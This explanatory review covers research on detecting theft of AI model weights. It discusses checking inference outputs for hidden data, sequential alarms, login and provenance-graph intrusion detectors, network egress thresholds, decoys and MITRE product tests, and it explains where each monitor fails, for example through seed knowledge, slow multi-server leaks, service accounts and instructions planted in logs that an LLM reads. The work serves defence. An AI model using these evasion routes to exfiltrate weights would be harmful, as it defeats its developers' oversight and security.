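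Answers from a commercial service may also vary more than those from a model run in a laboratory. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini model 1,000 times and arranged the answers as a tree that branched wherever they diverged. The tree branched at about 5 per cent of its points. The figure was 0.2 per cent when they repeated the test on their own machines with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but the researchers attribute much of the gap to the way large services distribute and combine requests.

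Karvonen and colleagues also tested a more sensitive check, in which the server sends a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations with its answer. This could detect a 4-bit model from just two tokens. It doesn't help against hidden data, however, because the fingerprint only shows that the model processed the text. A dishonest server can choose any words, run them through the genuine model and send a valid fingerprint.

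### The calculated limit on leakage

Seeded checking lets an intruder hide very little data in a model's answers. In the simplified model that Rinberg and colleagues use for some of their proofs, 98 of every 100 positions have only one acceptable token and the other two have two each. An intruder who keeps to acceptable tokens can send 2 bits in 100 tokens, or 0.02 bits per token. Choosing freely from the whole vocabulary would allow about 16 bits per token.

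The researchers took 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and generated answers of up to 500 tokens with four models of 3 to 30 billion parameters. At each position, they counted the tokens the verifier would accept, then used those counts to calculate the most data any method of concealment could carry. The limit of less than 0.5 per cent and the corresponding 200-fold slowdown are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens made the results slightly worse.

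The 0.5 per cent ceiling was calculated, not measured in a staged theft. In one respect this is better than testing a particular attack, because the ceiling also covers hiding methods that nobody has thought of yet. However, the experiment used ordinary customers' prompts. The researchers acknowledge that an intruder's accomplice might find prompts with many more near-ties, and that they don't know how much this would raise the ceiling.

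The paper gives the false-alarm rate per token as 10⁻² in one place and 10⁻² per cent, which is 100 times lower, in another. The axis of the plotted results is in per cent, so the correct figure is 0.01 per cent, or one honest token in 10,000. At that rate, about 5 per cent of honest 500-token answers would contain a flagged token, compared with nearly all of them at 1 per cent.

The 0.01 per cent figure counts only tokens classed as "dangerous". The likelihood score worked badly for some unusual words, and on Qwen3-30B-A3B it gave about 0.1 per cent of correctly chosen tokens the worst possible rating. To compensate, the researchers also used the token's rank in the model's original scores, before the random numbers were applied. They call a token "safe" if its likelihood is above the threshold. Below the threshold, a token is "suspicious" if it ranks among the model's top choices (the top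 eight, in their main results) and "dangerous" if it ranks lower.

The 200-fold slowdown assumes that suspicious tokens remain as rare as they are in honest traffic, where the researchers kept them below 0.5 per cent. A choice among eight tokens can carry up to 3 bits, so an intruder who sent only suspicious tokens could use nearly a fifth of the 16-bit capacity. This would slow the theft only about fivefold. Someone therefore has to count suspicious tokens and react when there are too many. The researchers deliberately don't specify how, because a developer can't know in advance whether an intruder will use one customer's answers, one machine's answers or a few words from every customer's answers.

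### Adding up the evidence

Counting over time brings back the problem of false alarms. A test that has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each day has a 97 per cent chance of at least one in a year. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) proposes a method that can run indefinitely while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 per cent.

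Their method records seven yes-or-no facts about each checked answer. The simplest is whether the answer contains any mismatch. This is weak evidence on its own, because between 41 and 87 per cent of honest answers contained one, depending on the model. The other six record whether a mismatch occurred where the two leading totals were far apart, each requiring a wider gap than the last. These are much stronger evidence, because honest machines disagreed on 10 to 40 per cent of tokens where the two totals were closest, but on fewer than 0.1 per cent where the gaps were widest.

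The test keeps a running score of the evidence that the server is dishonest. Suppose a certain kind of mismatch appears in at most 10 per cent of honest answers. The score starts at 1. Each answer with the mismatch multiplies it by 2.8, and each answer without it multiplies it by 0.8. On honest traffic the average multiplier is at most 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the score is not expected to rise. If an intruder's answers contain the mismatch 28 per cent of the time, the score will typically pass 200 after about 40 answers.

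The mathematician Jean Ville showed in 1939 that a gambler who makes only fair or unfavourable bets has at most a 1-in-200 chance of multiplying his stake by 200, however long he plays. An alarm set at 200 therefore has at most a 0.5 per cent chance of ever sounding on honest traffic. The researchers allow another 0.5 per cent for the chance that they underestimated the honest mismatch rates, bringing the total to 1 per cent. Their method keeps a separate score for each of the seven facts, adjusts the multipliers using only earlier answers, and raises the alarm when the average score reaches 200.

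The experiments used four open models, with 250 honest answers per model to set up the method and 250 other prompts to test it. In one of the two sets of tests, the simulated intruder knew the seed and so could work out which deviations would look most like honest noise and use only those. That set used three leak rates, which were slow (about 0.007 to 0.010 bits per token), medium (0.017 to 0.026) and fast (0.030 to 0.047). In the other set, the intruder didn't know the seed.

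| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Median answers before the alarm, intruder without the seed | Runs with an alarm within 250 answers, intruder with the seed (slow / medium / fast leak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 6 | 0% / 45.9% / 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 10 | 0% / 0% / 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 5.6% / 100% / 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 14 | 0% / 0% / 0% |

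The method detected the intruder who lacked the seed in every run and never raised a false alarm on the honest answers. Against the intruder who had the seed, it worked well at the fast rate on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-32B, but it failed almost completely on the two mixture-of-experts models. Those models had three to four times as many honest mismatches, including more at wide gaps, so the intruder had more noise to hide in. Four models are too few to show whether the mixture-of-experts design causes the difference.

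The intruder without the seed was also leaking faster, at 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, so the seed doesn't explain the whole contrast. But a real defender should worry about the seed, because in an ordinary installation the inference server chooses the tokens itself, and an intruder who fully controls the server also has the seed. Keeping it from him would require making the random choice on a separate protected machine. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues treat the intruder with the seed as a stress test because they don't want to assume that the seed would stay secret, but this is the realistic case for a state attacker who has taken over the whole server.

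On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the fast leak sends out only about 2,100 bits, or 270 bytes, in 250 answers. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model would take about 260 trillion tokens. Through a service that sends out a trillion tokens a day, the theft would take roughly nine months, even if every answer carried hidden data. In that time, the defender could collect far more evidence than the test did.

More answers won't help, though, if the intruder's mismatches stay below the rate that the method treats as honest. That rate is high because the researchers estimated it from only 125 answers and added a safety margin. A type of mismatch that never appeared in those 125 answers could appear in up to 5.6 per cent of later ones before the score began to rise. With 12,500 honest answers, the same formula would lower that limit to about 0.06 per cent. Large developers have plenty of answers, so they might detect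 leaks that this experiment missed, but nobody has published a test of this.

### Why the earlier alarm sounded on honest traffic

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues compared their method with an alarm based on the 2025 classification that went off at the first dangerous token. It never went off for the intruder without the seed, but it gave a false alarm in every matching run of honest traffic. In the tests with the seed, it gave false alarms in at least 98 per cent of honest runs.

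The alarm missed the intruder because his words ranked high in the model's original scores. A mismatch counts as dangerous only if the word is both low-ranking and unlikely under the seed, so his counted only as suspicious, however many there were. An honest server can trigger a dangerous mismatch because a large random number sometimes lifts a low-ranking word to the top. If numerical noise then makes the verifier disagree with that choice, the word also counts as unlikely under the seed.

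Even if such cases are very rare, an alarm that never discards past evidence will eventually sound. In one comparison on Llama-3.2-3B, it sounded in 98.4 per cent of honest runs, about what we'd expect if four of the 250 honest answers contained a dangerous token. Four in roughly 52,000 tokens is 0.008 per cent, close to the 0.01 per cent that Rinberg and colleagues reported. The token classifier was about as accurate as they had claimed, but the alarm rule built on it was useless because it flagged nearly every honest run.

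But Rinberg and colleagues hadn't proposed that rule. They had left pooling and escalation to whoever deploys the system, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the first-token rule as their own choice. The comparison shows that a developer needs a sensible way to combine the 2025 classifier's results to use it as an alarm. Other ways of combining them could still work, and an alarm that counted suspicious tokens might well have detected the intruder without the seed.

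The newer method also leaves open which answers should share a score. A developer with 10,000 servers could keep one score for each, but a 1 per cent lifetime risk on each server allows up to 100 false alarms across the fleet. With a single score for the whole fleet, one compromised server would contribute only one answer in 10,000, too few to stand out from the noise. Separate scores with a higher alarm level look better. Raising the level from 200 to 2 million would keep the risk of a chance alarm anywhere in the fleet at 0.5 per cent. Because the score grows by multiplication, an intruder's answers would take only about 2.7 times as long to reach the higher level.

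### What has to be true for the check to work

Both the 2025 limit and the newer alarm fail if an intruder can send one answer to the customer and log another. Rinberg and colleagues therefore want the gateway to keep a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, with digital fingerprints of each entry stored on several systems.

The verifier has to be trustworthy too. An attacker who can take over the inference servers may also be able to reach the verifier, which holds another complete copy of the weights. The researchers suggest running it with simpler software, on separate machines with a separate team, or with a version of the code from before the intrusion. It needs to send out little more than its verdicts, so operators can set a very low limit on its outgoing traffic.

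The seed also needs protection, because an intruder who can choose it can influence the model's words while every answer still passes the check. The paper contradicts itself on this point. Its description of the attacker lets outside users set the seed, but its list of assumptions says that no attacker may influence it. That assumption has to hold, because the guarantees largely fail without it. A service that lets customers pick their own seeds would have to remove that option or combine each customer's seed with a secret one.

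Comparing words can't reveal data hidden in the timing of messages, so Rinberg and colleagues recommend separate measures, such as sending replies at a steady pace.

The promised 1 per cent lifetime risk also holds only while the model, hardware, software and mix of customers' questions remain as they were when the developer measured the honest mismatch rates. Companies update their software constantly and customers' habits change, so the developer would have to measure these rates repeatedly. Each time, it must be sure that no intruder is already on the servers. Otherwise the baseline will include the intruder's activity, and the method will look only for behaviour worse than that. This is a serious weakness against state attackers, who can stay hidden for a long time.

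The test conditions were also easier than those in a real service. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues processed one request at a time, which removes variation in the number of simultaneous requests, the most common source of noise according to Rinberg and colleagues. None of the experiments covered speculative decoding, a common speed-up in which a small model drafts words that a large one accepts or rejects. Karvonen and colleagues expect the general approach to work there too, but each version of speculative decoding would need its own checking procedure.

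The largest model in any of these theft studies had 32 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size that outsiders estimate for frontier models. Size alone may not matter much, since the noisiest of the four models in the 2026 test had 7 billion parameters and Qwen3-32B was among the quietest. But that also means nobody can predict a frontier model's noise from these results, so the developer would have to measure it on its own machines.

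For the 2026 results, the researchers created 1,000 runs for each setting by drawing repeatedly from the same 250 answers, so the runs aren't independent tests. They do show that the order of the answers didn't decide the outcome. None of the runs produced a false alarm, but this is weak evidence of how often false alarms would occur in a service that handles millions of answers a day. The mathematical guarantee is better support for the low false-alarm rate, as long as its conditions hold.

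The results also lack independent confirmation. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote all three papers, and Rinberg and Karvonen worked on both of the 2025 ones. Warr's involvement suggests that at least one company that would need a solution is interested in the problem. None of the papers tests the theft alarm on a frontier developer's live traffic or measures the hours between a leak and the alarm. If the trusted machine checks its sample overnight, an alarm after 14 checked answers may still come the next morning.

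### What an alarm would mean, and what the check misses

An alarm from this system isn't proof of theft, because faulty software can cause the same mismatches. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks in 2025 and made the model produce Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. A developer might run the check to find such bugs as well, which would spread its cost over two uses. The check might also expose an intruder who had replaced the model on a server with an altered one, although none of the experiments tested deliberate sabotage.

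For suspected theft, Rinberg and colleagues suggest limiting the output of the customer or machine involved, isolating servers that repeatedly fail, and having people review the cases. A stricter developer could hold back each answer until it passed the check, and generate a new one if it failed. This would stop suspicious answers from being sent, but customers would wait longer and the developer would have to check every answer instead of a sample.

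An intruder can leak a small secret, such as an encryption key, before any alarm. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes. At the leak rates in the tests without the seed, the intruder had sent roughly 16 to 92 bytes by the median alarm, enough for a whole key on three of the four models. With the seed, on Qwen3-30B-A3B, he could have sent the key in about 30 answers without raising an alarm. If he has already copied an encrypted backup of the weights, and the key unlocks it, he can then decrypt the whole model.

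The check also can't detect distillation, because distillation uses the model's genuine answers. It doesn't detect someone who copies a checkpoint from storage, restores a backup, or uses an engineer's credentials to send the files to an outside account. These routes are much faster than hiding data in text, so an intruder who has the choice will probably prefer them. Inference verification becomes important only when a developer has secured these routes well enough that hiding data in answers is the intruder's best option. A training cluster serves no customers, so there are no answers to check.

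## Experiments on spotting intruders in logins, processes and networks

An intruder who copies a checkpoint straight from storage leaves traces in ordinary login, process and network records. The experiments on detecting these traces come from businesses, simulated networks and military research exercises, and none took place at an AI developer.

*HADES* (Liu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks on Active Directory, Microsoft's central login system for company networks. According to the study, conventional detectors recognise malicious software well but often miss stealthy attacks by advanced groups. A group that logs in with a stolen password may not need any malicious software, so researchers have tried to recognise intruders by their pattern of activity.

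### Following a person from login to login

*Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) looked for lateral movement in 15 months of login records from the file-storage company Dropbox. The records covered 784 million successful logins among 2,327 machines on its office network. Each record included the time, the two machines, the account and, for laptops, the owner.

Raising an alarm for every login that hasn't occurred recently would have produced more than 24,000 alarms, even after the researchers removed meaningless entries. Legitimate users make such logins when they cover for colleagues, come back from long holidays or need a machine they rarely use.

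The detector Hopper looks for a chain of logins in which a person switches to an account that isn't theirs and reaches a machine they haven't used in the past 30 days. Suppose an intruder controls Alice's laptop. He logs in to a shared server as Alice, finds the password of an administrator called Bob there, and logs in as Bob to the machine that manages everyone's permissions. On its own, the last login looks like Bob doing his job. Hopper connects it to Alice's login on the shared server shortly before, and raises an alarm because the chain began at her laptop and ended at a machine she never uses.

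The connection isn't always clear. Hopper links two logins if the second starts on the machine where the first ended, no more than 24 hours later. If Bob had also logged in to the shared server that morning, either of them could have made the final login. In such cases Hopper scores how unusual the chain is, using three counts from the past month:

- the number of days on which the rarest login before the switch of account occurred
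- the same number for the rarest login from the switch onwards
- the number of days on which any chain connected the first machine to the last.

For each count, Hopper works out the share of past chains that were more common, then multiplies the three shares to get a score. Shares of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.995 give a score of about 0.965. Hopper raises an alarm if this score is at least as high as any score on a list of the month's most suspicious chains. The company decides how long the list is, and the researchers allowed five chains for each day.

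Dropbox's records contained no known lateral movement, so the researchers inserted 326 simulated attacks, which started from the machines of 50 randomly chosen employees, and added one attack by Dropbox's own red team. The detector, Hopper, caught 309 of the 327 attacks (94.5 per cent) and raised 3,560 false alarms in 396 days, about nine a day. The best earlier detector raised 27,927 false alarms to catch the same number of attacks.

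A small team can manage nine alarms a day. The red team's attack ranked as the most suspicious unclear chain of its day, though only 45th in its month. But the 94.5 per cent detection rate is per attack, and Ho and colleagues counted an attack as detected if any one of its logins raised an alarm. Hopper cannot detect an intruder who has not both changed accounts and reached a new machine, and that machine may be the intruder's target.

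Hopper missed 18 attacks, half of them because the records listed the wrong owner or type for a machine. In the other nine, every login followed a route that the legitimate user had taken on at least three earlier days. Hopper would have caught those nine with a limit of 11 alarms a day instead of five. Dropbox's tight permissions also helped, because an intruder on 37 of the 50 employees' machines could not have reached a high-value server using only familiar logins. At a company where most staff can reach everything, an intruder might never need a second account, so Hopper would have nothing to detect.

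An intruder can also evade Hopper by moving between machines through a flaw that creates no login record. Or he can leave a program on the shared server, wait more than 24 hours, and let it act the next time Bob logs in. Hopper would then attribute the whole chain of logins to Bob.

### Learning what programs normally do

Login records show that someone reached a machine but not what they did there. To trace what they did, researchers use the operating system's record of each program's actions. They turn this record into a provenance graph, in which programs, files and network connections are points, and each action, such as reading a file, is a timestamped link between two points.

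Most of this work relies on data sets from 2018 and 2020, which come from exercises by DARPA, the American defence research agency, where a red team attacked monitored computers. *PIDSMAKER* (Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, 2026) prepared 13 of these data sets for other researchers, and three of them contain only one attack each.

Jiang, Bilot and colleagues (2025) presented Orthrus, a detector built on this data, in *ORTHRUS*. *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025) explains how it works. Orthrus first converts file paths, commands and network addresses into lists of numbers, so that similar names get similar numbers. A neural network is then trained on harmless activity to predict which kind of action links two points, given their names and the recent activity of each.

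Suppose the network has learned that a web server nearly always reads files from the folder of web pages. It gives "read" a probability of 97 per cent, and the server does read the file. A common measure of the error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, which here is 0.03. Later the server runs a file from a temporary folder, an event to which the network had given a probability of 0.1 per cent, so the error is 6.9.

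Orthrus sets its alarm level at the largest error it made on a separate stretch of harmless activity. If that error was 5, the second action exceeds the level. Orthrus then sorts the points above the level into two groups, reports only the more suspicious group, and traces the links around the reported points to reconstruct the attack. Its weakness is that a single strange event in the activity used to set the level, harmless or not, makes the detector less sensitive from then on.

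Many detectors of this type had near-perfect published scores. In *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt eight of them in a common framework and concluded that they weren't viable in practice.

The scores were high partly because some researchers had labelled every point within two links of the attack as malicious, and others had labelled everything that descended from its starting point. Suppose an attack involves 50 points but 5,000 are labelled malicious, and a detector flags 4,000 of those, including 10 real ones. It would be credited with finding 80 per cent of the attack without a false alarm, when it had found 10 of the 50 points and given an analyst 3,990 false leads. Jiang and colleagues checked the DARPA records by hand and found between 41 and 123 malicious points per data set, where earlier work had labelled thousands.

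Bilot and Pasquier list other faults. Some teams had used the test data when preparing their detectors. Many had tuned their own system carefully but compared it with rival systems they hadn't tuned at all. Results also varied widely between runs of the same system with the same settings.

The team then built a much simpler detector, Velox, which considers only the names of the two points and ignores everything they did before. It matched the best systems on five of seven DARPA data sets. Its simplicity makes it more practical to run on thousands of machines, but if names alone are enough to detect the attackers, the exercises may have been too easy. Bilot and Pasquier cite research that found they were, with artificial background activity and conspicuous attacks.

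### The same detectors on company machines

*How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five of the published detectors on data from a large technology company's security customers. The first test used staged attacks on two clean machines, one running Windows and one Linux. The table gives averages over ten runs. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random malicious item as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

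| Detector | Malicious items found, Windows | False alarms, Windows | AUC, Windows | AUC, Linux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 32 of 44 | 10,632 | 74% | 58% |
| Flash | 11 of 44 | 1,123 | 90% | 63% |
| Orthrus | 1 of 44 | 3 | 97% | 19% |
| Kairos | 42 of 44 | 2,821 | 94% | 29% |
| Nodlink | 22 of 27 | 1,056 | 78% | 85% |

Nodlink's totals are smaller because it judges only programs. An analyst would probably prefer Orthrus despite its having the worst result in the first column, since one of its four alarms was real and one is enough to start an investigation. Kairos found nearly everything but also raised 2,821 false alarms. *Kairos* (2023) reports that the detector outperformed the best earlier systems and could monitor machines as they ran. On the Linux machine, both Kairos and Orthrus did worse than guessing. The intruder there only installed a back door and contacted his own server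 a few times, which is closer to how a careful group behaves.

Results fell further when Xiao and colleagues trained the detectors on one machine and tested them on another, with AUC dropping by about 27 per cent on average. A real user's machine downloads files and opens network connections all day, so an intruder who does the same no longer stands out. The five detectors averaged 61 per cent on a real attack to mine cryptocurrency and 57 per cent on a real attack to steal information, though the best scored above 92 per cent on each.

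On machines whose activity changed often, three of the five detectors flagged more than 23 per cent of harmless items when there was no attack. The team's remedy cut the rate from about 25 to about 10 per cent, which would still mean about 2,000 false alarms on a machine with 20,000 harmless items.

These tests may be somewhat harsh, because the researchers kept each detector's original settings. However, they chose the attacks from those that a simpler set of rules had already flagged, which made the tests more lenient by excluding any attack stealthy enough to escape those rules.

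### Measuring how much leaves, and where it goes

The usual alarm rule for network flow records compares the amount of data a machine sends with its own history. For example, a hypothetical company has 50 servers that each send about 20 GB a day to the internet, with a standard deviation (the typical day-to-day variation) of 5 GB per server. The company sets the alarm four standard deviations above the average, at 40 GB a day.

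Sending 1 TB through one server in a day is about 25 times this level. At 10 gigabits a second, an intruder would use up the spare 20 GB in 16 seconds and need another 13 minutes to send the rest. A system that checks running totals every few seconds could stop the transfer before it finished, but one that reads hourly summaries would detect the transfer only afterwards.

He can instead slow the theft to just under 20 GB a day, which sets off no alarm but takes a little over 50 days. He can also split the load over all 50 servers, keeping each just under its limit, and finish in little more than a day. The company can detect the split by adding up the traffic of all its servers, which rises from 1 TB to nearly 2 TB. How much this rise stands out depends on whether the servers' traffic varies together. If each server varies independently, the standard deviation of the total is only 35 GB,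 and the rise is about 28 times that. If all the servers are busy on the same days, the standard deviation is 250 GB, and the rise may fall just short of the alarm level.

An intruder who spreads the theft over 50 days and 50 servers is much harder to find, because he adds only 0.4 GB a day to each server and 20 GB a day to the company's total. The company could add up the excess over many days, since a steady leak accumulates while random variation largely cancels out. But even if traffic varies independently across servers and days, the accumulated excess would on average not reach four standard deviations until day 50, as the last of the data leaves. The extra 20 GB a day is also only 2 per cent of the company's traffic, so it would look like slight growth in business.

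Defenders can also check where data is being sent. A large transfer to an address that the company has never used is suspicious at any speed, although if it is split into small pieces, someone must add them up to notice it. But an intruder can rent space from a cloud storage service that the company already uses, and the flow record then shows the service but not the account that received the data. Xiao and colleagues also found attackers who downloaded through Tor, a network of relays that hides the other end of a connection. Checking destinations works best on machines that should contact only a few known addresses, because the company can block all others and treat each attempt to reach them as an alarm.

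### Professional attackers among decoys

Defenders can use decoys without knowing what normal activity looks like, because nobody has a legitimate reason to touch them. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues) describes an experiment in which more than 130 professional red-team members attacked a simulated network. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the results for 123 of them.

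Each participant worked alone for a day on an identical network of 50 real machines, starting from a foothold inside it. For 60 participants, the researchers added 50 decoys, which answered scans much as real machines did, but every attack on them failed. The researchers also told about half of the participants, some with decoys and some without, that there might be deception on the network.

Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful break-in to a real machine. Just over half of their commands that named a machine's address included a decoy's address. The researchers found evidence that six participants in the groups with decoys stole valuable files, compared with 13 in the groups without. If decoys made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 18, so the evidence that decoys reduce theft is suggestive at best.

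The warning did not help the attackers avoid detection. Those warned of possible deception set off their first alarm after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for the others. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned participants went looking for the deception, and one participant complained of wasting a lot of time on it. Fewer warned participants tried to log in to a decoy (11 of 30, compared with 22 of 30 who were not warned), but the researchers attribute this to slower progress. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys. A company may therefore lose little by disclosing that it uses decoys. The wording may matter, though, because participants in an earlier pilot study started more slowly when the researchers told them specifically to expect decoys.

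The perfect detection rate is due in large part to the experiment's design. Half of the addresses were decoys, and a single packet to any of them raised an alarm, so anyone who scanned the network was certain to set one off. An intruder who picked three of the 100 machines at random would have a 12 per cent chance of avoiding every decoy. With 50 decoys among 5,000 real machines, that chance would be 97 per cent. A state attacker who has read the company's documentation, or who follows an engineer's usual route to the checkpoints, wouldn't pick machines at random.

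The participants also had no reason to fear discovery, because no defenders were watching the alarms. They had one day for work that more than half of them said normally takes a week or longer. The experiment therefore shows that decoys attract hurried professionals, but not how quickly a security team would respond.

*The Moonraker Study* (Shade, Rogers and colleagues) tested deception on the attacked machines and found it effective at keeping participants from completing a data theft. For weights, the equivalent is a fake checkpoint among the real ones. It has to look real when inspected, since an intruder who can read the job scheduler's history might notice that no job has ever loaded it. The company also has to exclude the decoy from backups and file indexing, or its own software will set off the alarm by reading it.

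### Language models and cluster records

A language model could read each alarm together with the surrounding log entries and decide whether an analyst needs to see it. In the earlier example of 10 true and 1,000 false alarms a day, a model that kept 95 per cent of the true alarms and dismissed 90 per cent of the false ones would leave analysts about 110 a day to check. About one in 12 of those would be real, compared with one in 100 before.

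There is little published evidence on whether language models can reliably detect a skilled intruder. *SoK* (2025) introduces OmniSec, which combines a language model with information about known attacks, current threats and the normal behaviour of the system it protects. Its developers claim that it outperforms the best earlier detectors on public benchmarks. However, older detectors that did well on public benchmarks did less well on company machines, and the language model's training data may have included descriptions of the benchmark attacks. Hugging Face used log triage in a real incident in 2026, but one incident isn't enough to estimate a detection rate.

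Using language models to read logs also creates a new weakness, because an intruder chooses some of the logged text, such as file names and commands, and could use it to give the model instructions. A company can limit the damage by letting the model rank alarms but not delete them.

Even less research seems to be public on finding intruders through the records of a training cluster. Such records could plausibly help, especially if a company combines its scheduler and storage logs with power readings, which show whether the processors did any work. A job that reads an entire checkpoint while its processors sit idle is copying the file rather than running the model. But backups do the same, and an intruder could run a pointless calculation to raise the power reading. Nobody appears to have published detection or false-alarm rates for a rule that flags such jobs.

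### From office networks to training clusters

The published detection rates may be too high for an AI developer facing a state attacker. The team that designed Hopper also designed 326 of the 327 attacks used to test it, and made the simulated intruders behave in ways Hopper was built to detect, moving between machines by logging in and collecting other people's passwords on the way. The DARPA data came with descriptions of what the attackers had done, which researchers used to label the malicious activity. A developer has no such labels for its own network. Even at Dropbox, the researchers reasonably counted every alarm unrelated to the red team as false, so they would have counted an alarm about a real, unnoticed intruder as false too.

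False alarms are also likely to be more common at an AI developer. In one of the main DARPA data sets, less than a fifth of the log entries were new to the detector for more than 96 per cent of programs. On a real company machine that Xiao and colleagues examined, that was true of only about 65 per cent of programs, and about 20 per cent were entirely unfamiliar. AI researchers write new code every day and run it on new data under new file names, so their machines may show even more unfamiliar activity.

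Service accounts, which are used by programs rather than people, cause a different problem. Ho and colleagues reduced false alarms to nine a day partly by ignoring automated logins, more than 16 million of which came from about 30 routes. Hopper also ignored about 42,000 single-step logins that used an approved service account. This was reasonable at Dropbox, where those accounts could do very little. At an AI developer, the service account that distributes new models may need to read complete checkpoints, which would make it valuable to an intruder.

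Suppose that such an account copies a 10 TB checkpoint twice in one night, over an internal link of 100 gigabits a second.

| | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Model distribution service | Model distribution service |
| Started by | The scheduler, for an approved release | A command on a researcher's workstation |
| Destination | Storage for the inference servers | A data-preparation machine with internet access |
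| Time taken | 13 minutes | 13 minutes |

Most of the methods would struggle to distinguish the first copy, which is routine, from the second, which should trigger an urgent alert. Hopper would not flag the second login if the service account were on its approved list. A process-history detector would record the same copying program reading the same file, and although the destination is new, new destinations are common in research. If the cluster makes 200 complete copies a day, one more adds 0.5 per cent to internal traffic. Monitoring at the network's edge would detect nothing until the data started to leave the network, and a decoy would help only if the intruder had accessed it on the way to the file.

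A narrow rule works much better. The company lists the permitted combinations of account, source and destination for complete checkpoint copies, and holds any other copy until a person approves it. If 190 of the 200 daily copies match the list, staff have ten to check, and some researchers have to wait. An intruder who can edit the list or get a false release approved will still pass as routine, so the company has to guard the list and the release process as closely as the weights.

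## Staged attacks on real organisations and products

Experiments on recorded data can count alarms, but they can't show whether a busy security team would have acted on them. Staged attacks come closer to showing this, and there are two main kinds. In a product test, specialists build a mock company network, attack it using a real hacking group's known methods, and record what each security product reports. In a red-team exercise, professional attackers break into a working organisation. A few trusted insiders know about the exercise, but the staff who look for intruders don't.

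A product test can show whether software raises an alarm. A red-team exercise also tests whether anyone recognises the intrusion and stops it, which is much harder.

### How MITRE scores security products

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs the best-known product tests, the ATT&CK Evaluations, which vendors enter voluntarily. ATT&CK is MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes how MITRE's analysts choose a hacking group, work out its methods from public reports and samples of its software, and recreate those methods in a complete intrusion into a simulated network.

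The latest published results date from December 2025. For that round, MITRE (2025) imitated two groups. Scattered Spider is a criminal group that tricks employees into giving it access and then exploits their company's cloud accounts. Mustang Panda is a Chinese state espionage group that uses custom malicious software for long intrusions. This was the first round to include attacks inside cloud services, which is important for any developer that stores weights there.

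The evaluators divide each attack into sub-steps and grade what a product shows for each one. Cynet, one of the vendors, explains the five grades that MITRE used in earlier rounds. Suppose that the intruder copies a server's password database. The grades would correspond roughly to these responses:

| Grade | What the product shows |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Telemetry | A record that a program copied the file |
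| General | A warning that the copying is suspicious |
| Tactic | A warning that someone may be stealing passwords |
| Technique | The same warning, with an explanation of how |

So a product could get some credit for a log entry that nobody had reason to read. According to another vendor, ESET, MITRE stopped counting telemetry as a detection in the 2024 round. MITRE also turned some sub-steps into tests for false alarms and measured how many detections each product generated, because vendors had been adjusting their products to flag everything.

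One round of MITRE's ATT&CK evaluations covered 19 vendors and, according to CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors*, imitated two kinds of ransomware and a North Korean-linked attack on Apple computers. The round also tested for false alarms, and William Booth, who managed the evaluations, says in the article that "some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates". If a product flags 60 per cent of malicious events and 70 per cent of harmless ones, a flagged event is more likely to be harmless than an event picked at random.

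In 2025, MITRE ran seven tests of whether products could block an attack. One was a false-alarm check containing only harmless activity, so a perfect product would have blocked nothing. Of the 11 vendors, Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* names three whose products blocked something anyway: Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos.

MITRE dropped another of the seven tests, in which an attacker changed the trust settings between login systems, because the attack was too hard to tell from legitimate administration. This leaves a gap in the results where defenders most need information, since an intruder with an administrator's rights can do a lot of damage through actions that administrators perform every week.

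### Perfect scores and missing vendors

Several of the 11 vendors advertised detection or coverage rates of 100 per cent, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025). Sophos, for example, claims alerts for all 90 sub-steps, 86 of them with the full "technique" grade. Its perfect score comes from a "configuration change" run, in which a vendor can adjust its product and retry the test, whereas a company can't rerun a real intrusion.

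The products differed much more in how many alerts they produced. Forrester found that CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET showed only a handful for each scenario, while Sophos and Trend Micro showed hundreds. The products with fewer alerts didn't necessarily detect less, because they combined related alerts into a single case, and many of the alerts from Sophos and Trend Micro were of low or medium severity. Still, an analyst can read five cases in a morning but probably not 500 alerts. Many products also missed activity on machines that didn't run their software, such as contractors' laptops.

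Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks did not take part in MITRE's 2025 round. Forrester thinks some vendors gave priority to work on their own products, and also mentions market conditions. Trifiletti describes the changes in participation as a natural result of vendors balancing products and market needs. Neither explanation helps a customer judge how the missing products would have scored. MITRE doesn't rank the vendors that take part, and the results don't show a trend because the attackers and the scoring change from round to round. The security company Field Effect (2026) announced in May that it would take part in an upcoming round.

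MITRE announces which groups it will imitate and builds the attacks from public reports, so vendors can study the same reports beforehand. Because the sub-steps aren't a random sample of everything that attackers do, we can't use a score of 90 out of 90 to estimate how often a product would miss such steps. If they were a random sample, we could be 95 per cent confident that the product misses no more than about 3.3 per cent of them.

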